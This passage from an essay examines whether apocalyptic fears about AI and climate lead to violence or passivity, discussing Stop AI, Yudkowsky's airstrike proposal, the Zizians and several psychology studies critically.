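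Stop AI, a smaller group, goes further than PauseAI by blocking the entrances of AI companies, but it too promises nonviolence. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman 2026) reports that Stop AI also condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Earlier, in November 2025, Stop AI had announced that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. The group said it had warned the police and the AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. The episode is worrying because the man was a founder. But members treated his turn to violence as a betrayal and reported it, which the elect at Münster did not do.

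Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known call for force in a March 2023 article for *Time*. He proposed an international ban on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such runs.

Yudkowsky was asking states to enforce an agreement, and he has said he opposes violence by individuals. Every law ultimately depends on force, and governments have attacked dangerous facilities before, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. A publicly announced rule that governments enforce is very different from a young man deciding by himself whom to kill. The proposal would still be extremely dangerous, and whether it makes sense depends on more than the size of the risk from AI.

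Suppose, using invented numbers, that an airstrike on a data centre had a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that killed a billion people. The expected loss would be 100 million lives. Suppose also that the data centre had a 5 per cent chance of producing an AI that killed all eight billion of us, and that the strike would remove this risk completely. The strike would then save an expected 400 million lives, so even someone with a modest estimate of the risk might approve of it. But if other people would probably build the same AI elsewhere, the strike might remove only a tenth of the risk. It would then be a terrible mistake, because it would save an expected 40 million lives and lose an expected 100 million.

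People can therefore talk themselves into drastic acts without being nearly certain of doom. When the stakes are this high, they need to be especially careful about assuming that the act will work. An attack on one executive would be wrong, and it would also be very unlikely to work. Other people would run the company, its competitors would carry on, and the public would have good reason to distrust anyone who gave the same warning. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty because they think stopping any single developer would not be enough.

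The Zizians are a different case, although critics often mention them alongside the others. The six deaths linked to the group occurred between 2022 and 2025. In California, several members allegedly attacked their landlord during a dispute over rent, and he shot one of them dead. The landlord was stabbed to death in January 2025. The parents of another member died in a shooting at their home in Pennsylvania, and a Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a gunfight in Vermont.

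None of the four victims from outside the Zizians worked on AI. The group came out of a community that worried about AI, and its members' belief in their own importance to the future may have made violence easier to justify. But fear of a superintelligence does not explain why anyone would kill a landlord. The members' deaths and the deaths they are accused of causing are much stronger evidence about a small, isolated group than about people who think AI is dangerous.

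### Whether gloom makes people give up

Flannery, a professor of religion at James Madison University in Virginia, thinks the phrase "climate apocalypse" makes people passive. She accepts that climate change could be catastrophic, but wants campaigners to stop using the phrase.

She describes five ways this happens. People who hear the phrase think about the end of the world but not the better world that believers used to expect afterwards. Christians who already await the end times may welcome disasters as signs of it. Others conclude that human effort is useless and wait for an inventor or a government to rescue them. People in rich countries see themselves as the innocents the story promises to save, although their emissions did much of the damage. And everyone can blame some evil larger than humanity.

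Flannery's first complaint is that climate campaigners have left out the hopeful half of the millenarian story, whereas most critics say that the campaigners are too millenarian. She prefers Greta Thunberg's line that our house is on fire, because people know what to do about a fire.

Flannery relies on theories about how symbols and shared memories work, supported by polls. In one large survey, 56 per cent of young people agreed that "humanity is doomed". The survey does not show that the word "apocalypse" caused this belief, or that those who agreed did less about climate change than those who did not. Some of the gloomiest people are very active. Seagrave found that grief moved Extinction Rebellion's activists to act, and Luke, the veteran who had no hope for the human race, liked the saying "When hope dies, action begins". But Seagrave met only people who had joined a protest movement.

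An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives a gloomy message. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) report such an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They collected the data between July 2022 and July 2023, according to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the dataset. Each participant received one of eleven treatments suggested by experts or, as a control, read a literary passage. One treatment used gloomy information about climate change to produce negative emotions. Others included writing a letter to someone in a future generation and making climate change feel closer to home.

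The researchers then asked people whether they believed climate change was a serious threat, whether they supported policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share a message on social media about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they measured how many pages of a dull task people would complete. The task involved picking out certain numbers on a screen, and the team paid for a real tree for each completed page, up to eight.

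The gloomy treatment increased willingness to share the message by 12.1 per cent, more than any other treatment, but it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. No treatment reduced support for climate policy, and writing the letter increased support the most, by only 2.6 per cent.

Gloom may not be the reason some treatments reduced tree planting. People who felt bad were keen to spread the word but less willing to do tedious work, which seems to support Flannery. But the letter, the attempt to make climate change feel closer and an appeal to work together also appeared to reduce planting, and none of these was mainly about gloom. The treatments that reduced planting also took the longest, and someone who has set aside half an hour for a survey has less time for trees after a long treatment. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other treatments increased planting,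 though some negative effects remained.

The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that gloom makes people passive. But a single message is a weak test of the effect of years of frightening news, and none of the tasks was as demanding as joining a campaign or giving up flying. The results cover only climate change, so they don't show whether a similar message about AI would lead people to write to a politician or to do nothing.

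For *End of world beliefs are common*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in total, then surveyed 1,409 American adults about the end of the world. They asked how soon it would come, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much control people felt they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Nearly a third of the Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime.

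Each person then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. The environmental risks included natural disasters and the technological ones included unregulated AI (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*), so the study has some bearing on both movements. People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action against them. Those who expected a divine power to cause the end were less willing to support it. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a news release from the University of British Columbia's psychology department, links the greater support for extreme action to believing both that the end is near and that humans are causing it.

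Climate and AI campaigners hold both of those beliefs, so on this evidence we should expect them to be active. But the extreme actions in the survey included spending a huge share of the national budget on the problem and imposing martial law. The finding therefore counts against Flannery's fear of passivity but gives some support to Hulme's fear for democracy.

The survey provides only modest support. People can tell a researcher that they would accept martial law without having to live under it, and most respondents presumably belonged to neither movement. The survey also cannot show whether the belief that the end is near came before the fear of AI, because someone who is already frightened of AI may start to believe it. People who thought that the end would be good tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also supported more extreme action to prevent it, which puzzled the researchers.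 In the university's release, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse saps young people's motivation, but the survey did not test this claim, which fits poorly with its main result.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied how anxiety shapes what people hope for and fear from AI. She attended a two-day conference in Britain where about sixty people, mostly young men, discussed using technology to end suffering and death. She also read discussions on the rationalist forum LessWrong, including the alarm over Roko's basilisk, an imagined AI that punishes people who did not help to build it. Singler suggests that AI disturbs people partly because they sense a mind where they do not expect one.

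In both places she found that anxiety came with calls to act. One speaker at the conference told the audience to do more than write journal articles. People who fear a dangerous AI can fund researchers or work on AI safety, and some critics suspected that the basilisk was a way to raise money.

Singler's examples are evidence against the claim that fear of AI always produces passivity. But she studied people who had chosen to attend a conference or write on a forum, so her method could not count those who read about the end of the world, felt frightened and stopped reading. She also finished her research before chatbots brought the subject to a much wider public.
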